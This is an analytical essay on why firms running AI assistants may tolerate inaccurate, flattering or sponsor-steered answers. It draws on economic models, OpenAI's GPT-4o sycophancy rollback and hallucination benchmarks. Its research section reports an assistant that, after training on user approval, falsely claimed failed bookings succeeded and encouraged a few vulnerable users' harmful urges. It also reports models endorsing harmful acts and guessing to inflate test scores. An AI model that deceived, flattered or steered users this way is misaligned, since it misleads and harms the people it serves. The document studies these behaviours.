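commission > chance that she notices × chance that a user who notices leaves × value of keeping her

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm earns a $5 commission for steering a user toward a sponsored product, 20% of users who notice the steering leave, and each user is worth $100 in future profit. If 10% of users notice, the expected loss is $2 (0.1 × 0.2 × $100), so steering is profitable. If half notice, the expected loss rises to $10 and the firm loses money. The firm breaks even when 25% notice, slightly more than the 22% who reported bias when Salvi and colleagues had an assistant promote books persuasively.

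If the firm earns commission on both suitcases, recommending the $180 one instead of the $120 one would gain it only the difference between the two commissions, which is $6 at the 10% rate used earlier.

The value of keeping a user varies even more. A subscriber to ChatGPT's Go plan pays $96 a year. At the pace reached after Cyber Monday, OpenAI's ads brought in about $3.50 a year for each of the roughly 850 million people who used ChatGPT for free in 2025. Some of those people will subscribe later, so they are worth more than their ad revenue, but a firm still has much less to lose by steering them than by steering subscribers.

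The test treats each user separately, which understates the risk to the firm. If a journalist documents steering, the firm could lose thousands of users at once, and a regulator could fine it.

### Advice that buyers cannot judge

How many users notice a bad answer depends on the question. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, describe a standard classification of goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers know what they are getting with petrol, can inspect clothes before paying, and find out how good a wine is by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge well even afterwards. Car repairs are a common example. The mechanic knows what the car needs and the owner does not, so the mechanic can charge for unnecessary work. Dulleck and Kerschbamer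 (2006) point out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the owner still worries about this after the car is running and the bill is paid.

An assistant's answers can fall into any of these groups. A user who asks for a train time finds out at the station whether the answer was right. One who asks which pension to choose may not know for thirty years whether the advice was good, and even then cannot tell how much of the result was luck. Advice about suitcases is harder to judge than the suitcase itself, because a buyer who follows a recommendation for a hard case will learn whether it lasts, but not whether a soft one would have served her better.

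The comparison with a mechanic is limited because a mechanic's business both finds and fixes faults, so it profits from unnecessary repairs. The provider of an assistant that sells nothing has no such incentive unless it earns commissions. Users can also get a second opinion from another assistant in a minute, while a car owner has to drive to another garage.

A firm can have three different commercial reasons to put up with inaccurate answers, and each would leave a different pattern:

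| Reason | What the firm gains | Which way the errors lean | A test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the error costs too much | Lower costs | Wherever the model or its sources are weak | Give the model more time or better sources |
| The error pleases the user | More return visits and renewals | Towards what the user believes or hopes | Change the opinion the user expresses |
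| Somebody pays for the error | Commission or advertising revenue | Towards whoever pays | Change who pays |

### Errors that cost too much to remove

An assistant can usually make fewer mistakes by using a larger model, reasoning for longer or checking more sources, but all of these cost money. By Rijo's figures, 10,000 tokens of reasoning added about 10 cents to the price of an answer from Gemini 4 Argon. Suppose this reduces serious errors from 5% of answers to 3%, users notice one error in ten, and a fifth of those who notice leave. If each user who leaves would have brought in $100 of future profit, the firm saves 4 cents per answer (0.02 × 0.1 × 0.2 × $100), so it would lose money on the extra reasoning.

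The reasoning might still be worth its cost to users. If each serious error costs a user $20 on average, the reasoning would save 40 cents per answer, four times its cost. Even with no sponsor involved, the firm declines to use it because the firm receives only a small part of that benefit. Charging more for more careful answers could solve the problem, but only if users could tell that the answers were better.

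A firm may also underinvest in the material that future answers depend on. *AI and the Collapse of the www* (Chan, 2026) models a platform that answers questions from web pages and sends few readers on to the publishers, who then lose the revenue that pays for new articles. The platform takes too little account of this loss, and costly information can start to disappear from the open web. This happens in the model even though the platform's answers are accurate and its users are rational, so answering accurately now can make later answers worse.

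### Errors that please the user

A firm that wants a reputation for accuracy can have a reason to tell people what they already believe. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed this for news outlets in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). In their model, a report names one of two possibilities. Some outlets always report the truth, while others have poorer information and choose their reports strategically.

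For example, suppose users think there is a 70% chance that hard suitcases last longer than soft ones. They also think an assistant is equally likely to be always right or right only 80% of the time. The perfect assistant will say "hard" 70% of the time. The weaker one, if it reports honestly, will say "hard" 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). Hearing "hard" therefore raises a user's confidence that she has the perfect assistant from 50% to 53%, and hearing "soft" lowers it to 44%. When the weaker assistant's evidence points to "soft", that answer has a 63% chance of being correct, but saying "hard" would make the user more confident that she has the perfect assistant.

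Checking can reverse this. If the user finds out the truth, a correct answer raises her confidence to 56% and a wrong one reduces it to zero. With these numbers, the weaker assistant does better by being honest if users assume its answers are honest and check more than about 38% of them.

The result depends on there being only two possible answers. When Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, allow the answer to be any number, such as how many years a suitcase will last, the incentive to conform disappears. In their setup, an AI firm advertises how reliable its model is, but the user does not know whether it is equally reliable on her question. A reliable model gives its own evidence a lot of weight, so its answers often differ greatly from what the user expected. A less reliable model should stay closer to her expectation, but it can look more reliable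 than it is by exaggerating the difference.

Suppose the user expects the suitcase to last five years. In weighing its own evidence against the user's expectation, the advertised model would give its evidence 90% of the weight, but on suitcases the actual model's evidence should get only 40%. The actual model's best estimate is seven years, two more than the user expected. If nobody checks, the firm protects its reputation best by multiplying that difference by 1.5 (the square root of 0.9/0.4), which makes the assistant's answer eight years. If users check every answer, the best multiple falls to about 1.1 and the answer to 7.2 years. Cheng and Reshidi prove that checking at a constant rate reduces the exaggeration but never removes it.

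Sycophancy returns when users check mainly the answers that surprise them. Answers close to a user's own view then get less scrutiny, which benefits a firm whose model is often wrong. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than others, the firm does best by moving some answers closer to the user's view than the evidence justifies. The analysis assumes that the firm gets no reward for agreement itself. Sycophancy also varies by topic, and it disappears where the model is nearly as reliable as advertised or has almost no relevant information.

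These results depend on the demanding assumption that the firm commits in advance to a rule for turning evidence into answers, and that users know the rule. Real users do not know how a firm trained its AI, and the firm has aims besides looking reliable. The theoretical model is therefore more useful for explaining how selective checking can encourage flattery than for estimating how much flattery it causes.

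Some users may simply enjoy agreement. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers dislike both slanted reports and reports that contradict their beliefs. The first dislike grows with the square of the report's distance from the evidence, and the second with the square of its distance from the reader's belief. Suppose a reader believes suitcases last ten years and the evidence indicates six. If she minds slant and contradiction equally, she will prefer a report that gives eight years.

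A newspaper can slant a story without printing anything false. If unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, one paper can report that 200,000 more people are out of work and quote a gloomy economist, while another reports a rise of "just 0.2 percent" and quotes an optimist.

In the model, readers who want only information get unslanted news even from a monopoly. If readers share a belief and like to see it confirmed, a second newspaper lowers prices, but both papers slant the same way. When readers disagree, the papers slant towards opposite extremes. Someone who reads both can then work out roughly what happened, because the slants tend to cancel out.

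That remedy works less well with assistants, because an assistant can give each user a different answer, whereas a newspaper prints the same story for all its readers. Cheng and Reshidi illustrate this with two people who ask about intermittent fasting. One suggests that it is well supported and the other that it is a fad, and the assistant tells both that they are right. If the first person asks a second assistant that behaves the same way, it will also tell her that she is right.

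Mullainathan and Shleifer's model assumes that people like having their views confirmed, which is its main weakness for this purpose. People may enjoy agreement about politics and still want the truth about a suitcase they are about to buy. Users can also allow for flattery if they expect it. In a simple model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), users who correctly estimate how sycophantic an assistant is discount its advice by the right amount on average, so flattery does not distort their choices. Users who underestimate it stay too close to their original views.

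### Errors that somebody pays for

Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, study an adviser who recommends one of two products and receives a commission from its maker. The adviser also cares whether the product suits the customer, because of conscience, possible fines or the risk of losing future business. Call the value that the adviser places on a suitable choice w. The adviser then recommends the hard suitcase if

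chance that the hard suitcase suits her better > 1/2 − (commission on hard − commission on soft) / (2 × w)

With commissions of $18 and $12 and w at $20, the adviser recommends the hard suitcase whenever it has more than a 35% chance of being the better choice. If w is $100, the threshold rises to 47%, which is close to honest advice. If w is less than $6, the adviser recommends the hard suitcase regardless of the evidence.

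In this model, sellers choose their commissions. Two sellers with the same costs offer equal commissions, so the adviser has no financial reason to favor either and recommends the more suitable product. If one seller can supply its product at a lower cost, it offers a higher commission and wins more recommendations. Some of this shift is useful because it directs customers to the product that costs less to make.

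Disclosure lowers commissions, because customers who see a higher commission will pay less for the product. But it lowers the cheaper producer's commission more, which can leave that producer with too few customers if the adviser already cares a lot about suitability. Disclosure works best when the adviser cares little about suitability. Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* describes it as good policy when a broker's future reputation does not matter. An AI assistant that serves millions of free users, each worth little to the firm, may be closer to that situation than a family doctor.

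The reassuring result about equal commissions depends on both sellers paying. A small luggage maker that pays nothing cannot offset a large one's commission. The main model also assumes that the adviser always prefers some sale to none, so it leaves out the possibility of advising a customer to keep their old suitcase. It also assumes that customers understand the adviser's incentives, which many users of an AI assistant do not.

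A firm paid for visits rather than sales has a different reason to send people to the wrong place. Hagiu and Jullien (2007), in *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, consider a website that knows which of two shops a visitor would prefer and earns money whenever she visits either. Suppose it earns $1 per visit. If it sends 100 people straight to the right shop, it earns $100. If it sends them to the wrong shop first, it earns $2 from each person who then visits the right one, but some people will stop using the site. It still earns more than $100 if over 50 of them stay. Supermarkets do something similar when they put the milk at the back of the shop. Hagiu and Jullien also suggest that the website may divert people to influence the prices a shop charges, which depend on which customers reach it.

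An assistant that charges by the click faces the same choice between traffic and revenue per visit. Shoppers in this model recognise the right shop when they reach it, but a user who receives a single recommendation may buy the wrong suitcase and stop looking. The firm would then lose less traffic than the model predicts.

An intermediary's bias towards one seller does not always harm consumers. *A model of biased intermediation* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2019) distinguishes between markets where the interests of sellers and consumers align and markets where they conflict. For example, a free app that earns more when people use it more has a reason to improve, and that reason is stronger when an intermediary's favour brings it more users. In such markets, de Cornière and Taylor find that the favoured firm invests more than its rival, and consumers can be better off than without bias. Where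 a seller gains by charging more, the favoured firm raises its prices and consumers lose. Most suitcase sales look like the second kind, since the maker sets a price and the buyer pays it, though a maker that competes mainly on quality could fall between the two.

### Why a subscription does not guarantee accuracy

Hagiu and Jullien found in *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation, and Platform Competition* that a platform that charges users for access, as with a subscription, has less reason to divert them, because users will pay less for a service that wastes their time. In their earlier paper, access fees reduced diversion but did not generally end it, because the platform still earned money from the shops.

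A firm funded entirely by subscriptions has no sponsor to favor, but the other two reasons for inaccurate answers remain. Cheaper replies raise its profit until users notice, and errors that flatter users can lead them to renew.

Subscription services can even make biased recommendations when nobody pays them to do so. Drugov and Jeon (2026), in *Dynamic Recommendation Bias*, model a video service, similar to Netflix, that offers its own programmes and another company's. It pays the other company a fixed fee, so its costs don't depend on which programmes subscribers watch. If the two companies dealt with each other only once, the service would earn the most from unbiased recommendations, because satisfied users pay a higher subscription.

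When the service and the other company have to negotiate again, the service gains from bias in two ways, because users learn about their own tastes from its recommendations. If it recommends its own programmes more often, more users conclude that they prefer them, and the service can threaten more credibly to do without the other company. It can also recommend whichever catalogue is generally better, even to people who would prefer the other. They then expect more from the service and will pay more for it next time.

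The bias can be large. Under the paper's formula, if both catalogues are equally good and the companies have equal bargaining power, the service recommends its own programmes to everyone in the first period, although half the users would prefer the other company's. If the service has 80% of the bargaining power, it recommends its own to 67% of users.

An AI firm could be similarly tempted to bias its recommendations if it licensed articles from publishers while promoting its own products, or negotiated with shops whose customers came through its assistant. But the model includes only one platform and assumes that users follow its recommendations without seeing the bias, whereas people who can easily find a programme by its title need recommendations less.

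### When advertisers want accurate matching

Advertisers generally don't want to pay for clicks from people who won't buy. Suppose a luggage shop makes $60 on each suitcase. If 2% of the people who click on its ad buy one, a click is worth $1.20 to the shop. If better matching raises that share to 6%, a click is worth $3.60, and the shop can bid three times as much. Returns strengthen the incentive to match ads well, because a shop that has to refund unhappy buyers would rather not attract them.

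A platform can earn more by learning what a user needs before showing an ad. *Advertising in the Age of AI Conversations*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, reports that waiting helps most when products differ greatly, because the risk of a poor match is then higher.

Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2026), in *From Conversations to Mechanisms*, design payments that would make use of this common interest. An assistant recommends products over several rounds, and the user buys, leaves or asks another question. The advertisers know things about her preferences that the platform does not. If what they pay depends on how she responds, they do best by revealing what they know, which lets the assistant find the most suitable product. Several of the researchers work at Google, which could use such a system. However, a purchase shows only that the recommendation persuaded her, and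 she has to use the product to find out whether the recommendation was right.

Matching an ad to the right user also differs from giving that user accurate advice. The luggage shop wants the platform to know that this user flies every month and has $200 to spend, but it doesn't want the assistant to tell her that a rival sells a better case for $120.

### Models of assistants funded by ads

Two models published in 2026 deal directly with how an assistant should combine ads and subscriptions.

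Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, ask when a firm should put an ad in a reply to someone who does not subscribe. An ad earns money at once. A reply without one improves the user's experience, which makes her more likely to come back and eventually subscribe. The firm should show the ad only if

chance that she uses the reply × ad revenue ≥ future profit lost by showing the ad

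If an ad is worth 4 cents and the user has a 50% chance of using the reply, the firm should leave the ad out whenever an ad-free reply would add more than 2 cents to future profit. This rule is close to the steering test, except that here the user reacts to ads she can see. The firm should show fewer ads to people who dislike them and to people who are about to subscribe.

In a simulation of 500 users over 20 periods, showing an ad with every reply brought in more money at first, but more users left and fewer subscribed. Ad-free replies later did not make up for this. Stronger competitors led the firm to show fewer ads, because users could switch to them.

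The result follows partly from Zhang and colleagues' assumptions that ads drive users away and that a good experience keeps them. The effect of competition also depends on an assumption about how rivals change the long-term value of ad-free replies. More importantly, the firm in the model chooses only whether to include an ad. The model therefore leaves out hidden recommendations, which might bring in revenue without driving users away if users took them for honest advice.

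*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a monopoly that chooses the quality of its answers, the number of ads and the price of each plan. Ads make answers less useful, for example when a sponsor influences a recommendation or users hold back private details. But better answers make the ads more valuable, because an AI that understands the user can match ads to them more accurately.

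A firm that sells only subscriptions has a reason to withhold quality from its cheap plan, because a good cheap plan would draw people away from the expensive one. If the value people place on quality is spread evenly from zero to some maximum, the firm offers nothing useful to the half who value quality least. Advertising can make it profitable to serve some of these people, who are then better off.

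Advertising can leave some users worse off, including subscribers who never see an ad. If a firm offers plans with some ads between its free and ad-free plans, it makes those middle plans worse than they would be without advertising. Subscribers then have less reason to leave the ad-free plan, so the firm can charge more for it without improving it.

In some settings, a moderate limit on ads leaves users better off than either no limit or a ban. The limit makes answers more useful, while a ban removes the money that paid for some of them. Cheaper computing can lead a firm to improve its answers and show fewer ads. Its advertising revenue may still rise because each remaining ad is worth more.

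Ji and colleagues assume that users know how useful each plan is, including any effect of ads. This is reasonable for a visible ad or a daily message limit, but much less so for a biased recommendation. If users overestimate the quality of the free plan, the firm loses less by making it worse. The model also has only one firm, so users who dislike every plan cannot switch to a rival assistant.

### When competition helps

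Competition makes it easier for users to leave, but they must first notice a bad recommendation. In the steering test, suppose rival assistants are so good that everyone who notices one leaves. If only 1% of users notice, the expected loss is $1 per user (0.01 × 1 × $100), so steering them for a $5 commission is still profitable. Competition can also reduce the profit from each user. If 10% notice, and competition doubles the chance that they leave from 20% to 40% but halves each user's value from $100 to $50, the expected loss stays at $2 and the firm has no more reason to be honest than before.

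In earlier work described in *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026), Jagadeesan and colleagues found that competition between recommendation platforms need not produce results that match users' interests. Competition helps most with failures that users notice, such as slow replies, intrusive ads and wrong train times. On questions about pensions or medical treatment, where mistakes are harder to notice, a firm may win more customers by sounding confident than by being right.

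Letting an AI agent compare products could make errors easier to find, since an agent can check ten shops as thoroughly as one. It could also make errors easier to exploit, because an agent with a known weakness, such as a tendency to choose products near the top of a page, can repeat the same mistake across millions of purchases. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) argues that this weakens a platform's incentive to treat consumers honestly, because exploiting the agent becomes profitable.

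The people best able to detect errors may also get better answers. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), an AI gives better-informed people more informative and less slanted political advice. If the same holds for shopping, a frequent flyer who already knows about suitcase wheels would get better advice than someone buying her first suitcase.

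## What firms have done about flattery and errors

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. ChatGPT carried no ads at the time, so no sponsor stood to gain. OpenAI then published two accounts of what went wrong, which show much about how it weighed users' approval against the quality of its answers.

### How training on approval can reward agreement

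OpenAI explained how it trains the models behind ChatGPT in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Developers first train a model to imitate good replies, which people or other models have written. They then use reinforcement learning, which repeats three steps:

1. The model receives a prompt and writes some replies.
2. Software scores each reply on several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.
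3. The software adjusts the model so that replies with high scores become more likely and replies with low scores less likely.

The outcome depends on how much each signal counts. Suppose a user writes that she has more or less settled on the $180 hard suitcase, although the $120 soft one would suit her better. One reply agrees with her and another explains why she should reconsider. With invented scores, the totals might look like this:

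| Reply | Accuracy | User approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with her | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Explains why she should reconsider | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Once approval makes up more than about 57% of the total, training favours the reply that agrees, even if nobody intends it to. Users' votes are useful most of the time because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But votes mislead when the user is mistaken.

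### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to its GPT-4o model combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes that people give ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. By the company's own account, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

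Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, checks for safety risks and has experienced staff talk to the model. It also runs an A/B test with a small number of users, tracking their votes, preferences and usage. The update generally did well in the automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some of the staff said that the model "felt" slightly off. None of the tests measured sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI weighed its testers' unease against its users' approval and released the update.

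OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Nothing in either account suggests that OpenAI intended the model to flatter users. But it decided to launch based on votes and usage, and flattery can improve both. The people who raised the warning could not quantify their concerns. This flattery was crude enough for the company to notice over a weekend, but a milder change in the same direction would probably have passed the same tests and might have stayed in place.

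OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let behavioural problems, including hallucination and deception, block a launch even when the A/B tests look good. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users tire of, but it would do little about flattery they keep enjoying.

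### When only a few users reward flattery

The GPT-4o update was easy to spot because it affected everyone. Six months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how training on approval could go wrong for a small group while everyone else got normal answers. They further trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users.

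In one test, an assistant's ticket-booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give the assistant a bad rating if it admitted the problem. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had gone through. In other cases it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. The assistant learned this behavior from ratings given before users could find out that they had no ticket, and no airline had paid for it.

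In another test, users told a chatbot therapist about urges to take drugs or turn violent. Williams and colleagues made 2% of the users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their urges. The researchers also gave them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage them, but still gave the other 98% proper advice.

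This behaviour is hard to detect from average scores. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. At that rate, if a tester tried 1,000 randomly chosen users and the model harmed every gameable one, about 20 conversations would go wrong and the rest would look fine.

The researchers tried two remedies, which helped only in part. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the booking assistant from lying about its bookings, but the assistant then steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

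The users were simulated and the models were small, though the larger Gemma 2 models behaved similarly. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that one of their four scenarios was unrealistic. In that scenario, users enjoy doing something harmful and then rate the chatbot more highly. The experiments are best read as showing that training on votes can produce targeted flattery. They do not measure how often commercial assistants do it.

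### Whether users come back to a flatterer

Real people's preferences matter more for a firm's incentives, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured them in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and found that the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

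The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| Participants' ratings | Imagined conflict | Imagined conflict, with the reply credited to a person or an AI | Real conflict, live chat |
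|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The live chat, which was closest to ordinary use, had the smallest effects, but they were all in the same direction. The flattered participants underestimated how much reason they had to apologise, and they liked the chatbot better. Many described the flattering version as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, participants trusted advice less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

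Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, which goes somewhat further than their evidence. Participants said after a single session that they would come back, but the researchers did not check whether they did, or whether any later lost a friend over the advice and blamed the chatbot. The study also compared sycophantic replies only with replies that took the other side. It had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. A firm might lose fewer users with an honest reply that found fault on both sides. The GPT-4o episode suggests that firms also have some reason to reduce flattery that people recognise, because it embarrasses them, but that flattery mistaken for objectivity can improve their ratings.

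Firms say they are not trying to hold people's attention. In August 2025 OpenAI said it did not judge ChatGPT by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether users left having done what they came to do. It also said it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are a better sign of usefulness than minutes spent, but participants in all three experiments expected to return more to the flattering AI. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model not to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance.

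When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them, and acknowledged that such reductions can lower user satisfaction. Many users objected to losing GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Some of them missed its warmth and others had built their work around it, so the protest was not simply a demand for flattery. But it showed OpenAI that its subscribers noticed a change of manner immediately, whereas users do not notice most factual errors so quickly.

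### Why tests reward guessing

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucinations to two causes, one statistical and one involving incentives.

The statistical cause lies in the first stage of training, when a model learns to continue text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, so a model has little basis for an answer if a person's birthday appears only once in its training text or not at all. The researchers proved for a simplified case that a model's rate of false answers after this stage should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes. The researchers also asked the Chinese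 model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know. But most tests of AI models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A model that is 30% sure of an answer scores 0.3 on average if it guesses and 0 if it says "I don't know", so guessing is always better. On a 100-question test, a model that knows 60 answers and has a 30% chance on each of the other 40 gets, on average, 72 right and 28 wrong if it guesses. If it abstains on those 40, it gets 60 right and none wrong, but ranks well below a model that guesses.

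Taking off a point for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking, since the guesser would score 44 and the cautious model 60. If a wrong answer loses L points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% when L is 1 and 75% when L is 3.

The researchers gave a real example in a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy score was slightly lower. When the researchers included the scoring rule in the question, with the penalty for a wrong answer, GPT-5-mini scored higher.

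One simple remedy for errors is to have a model answer each question twice, judge whether its two answers agree, and abstain if they don't. In a test on 4,326 questions, this reduced errors for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it also reduced the number of correct answers, because the models sometimes discarded guesses that were right. A firm that adopted the method would therefore see its accuracy score fall, and it would pay more because it would have to run the model three times per question.

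Kalai and colleagues want the makers of leading tests to state in each question a penalty for wrong answers. That is a sensible reform, though three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and their explanation puts much of the responsibility on the test makers. AI firms choose which scores to advertise and which model to release, and they could give more weight to errors without waiting for the tests to change. In its summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI writes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

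### Error rates in AI search

Retrieval should help with facts that a model has not learned, but it can also cause new errors, such as citing a page that does not support the claim. The largest test, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), covers news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised 22 broadcasters in 18 countries for the study. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters asked the free versions of four assistants 30 questions that had come from audiences, in 14 languages. Journalists then rated 2,709 replies.

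The BBC/EBU study found at least one significant issue in 45% of the AI replies. Its guidance defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user, which includes more than false statements. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of replies, compared with 20% for accuracy and 14% for missing context.

| Assistant | Replies with any significant issue | Replies with a significant sourcing issue |
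|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The assistants did best on simple, stable questions. Sourcing aside, journalists found significant issues in 9% of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 47% of replies about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which kept changing. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in an earlier BBC test. One would expect this if developers had rewarded the models for always answering, though it could also mean that the models had become less cautious about political subjects.

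The broadcasters have an interest in the result, because they were judging how assistants used their own journalism and they want regulators to act and AI firms to give them more control over their content. Each question also asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have produced more sourcing problems than a normal question would. But the EBU also reported improvement. In the BBC's own set of replies, the share with significant issues fell from 51% in the earlier test to 37%.

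Later tests have compared assistants with search engines, which the broadcasters did not. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that in August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on foreign propaganda. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026) reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories, which came from China, Iran and Russia, and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

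The chatbots did well, but the test probably favoured them because it used known falsehoods, for which fact-checkers may already have published corrections that a model could retrieve. It is harder to explain why the summaries did worse. Search engines may use cheaper models for them, but the test did not examine costs, and the difference could equally come from the pages the systems retrieved.

A reply can also mislead even if every fact in it is correct. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes audits in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement, and so lent some legitimacy to conspiracy theories. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact devoted the first report from its AI benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, to what it calls chatbots' "confidence problem".

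### Which errors firms tolerate

Readers cannot tell from an error rate alone whether a firm was unable to do better or chose not to. Some of the mistakes in these tests seem to result from technical difficulty. Nobody can train a model to know an unpublished birthday, and journalists also make mistakes when a death toll changes by the hour.

Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its replies, while three competitors, tested at the same time on the same questions, had them in less than a quarter of theirs. The technology of mid-2025 evidently allowed much better sourcing, so the difficulty of the task explains only a small part of Gemini's result. Google may have considered the repair too expensive or too unimportant, or it may not have known how bad the problem was, and outsiders cannot tell which.

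The clearest evidence of tolerance for errors comes from OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update. OpenAI wrote that, until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track overall progress than to block launches. Some tolerance was unavoidable, since a rule against all errors would have kept every model off the market. But OpenAI already had blocking tests for other dangers, mostly malicious use, and could have set a limit for false statements too. It has since promised to treat hallucination and deception as possible reasons to stop a launch.

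A firm's failure to adopt a known remedy is weaker evidence. Having a model answer twice and comparing the answers makes it more reliable, but also makes it refuse some questions it would have got right. Someone trying to remember the name of a film may well prefer a guess to a refusal, but a model should not guess at the dose of a medicine. A firm that applied the same threshold to both questions would save itself trouble but put the person asking about medicine at risk.

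These tests relate to two of the three reasons for inaccurate answers, cost and the wish to please users. None of them checked for errors that favour an advertiser.

### What errors cost the firm

Public embarrassment can bring quick corrections. In May 2024, soon after Google introduced AI Overviews to all American users, people circulated answers that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating a rock a day. Within about a week, Google made more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on the use of satire and of posts by ordinary users. Like OpenAI's flattery, these errors were funny and easy to recognise, so they attracted attention that a wrong date in a summary of a trade dispute would not.

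Many users are poorly placed to notice errors. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Most would therefore never discover that a source does not support the answer. In a BBC survey cited by the EBU, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35.

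In the same research, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. When a firm's assistant misquotes the BBC, some of the reputational damage may therefore fall on the BBC, which had no say in the answer. This weakens the firm's incentive to be careful.

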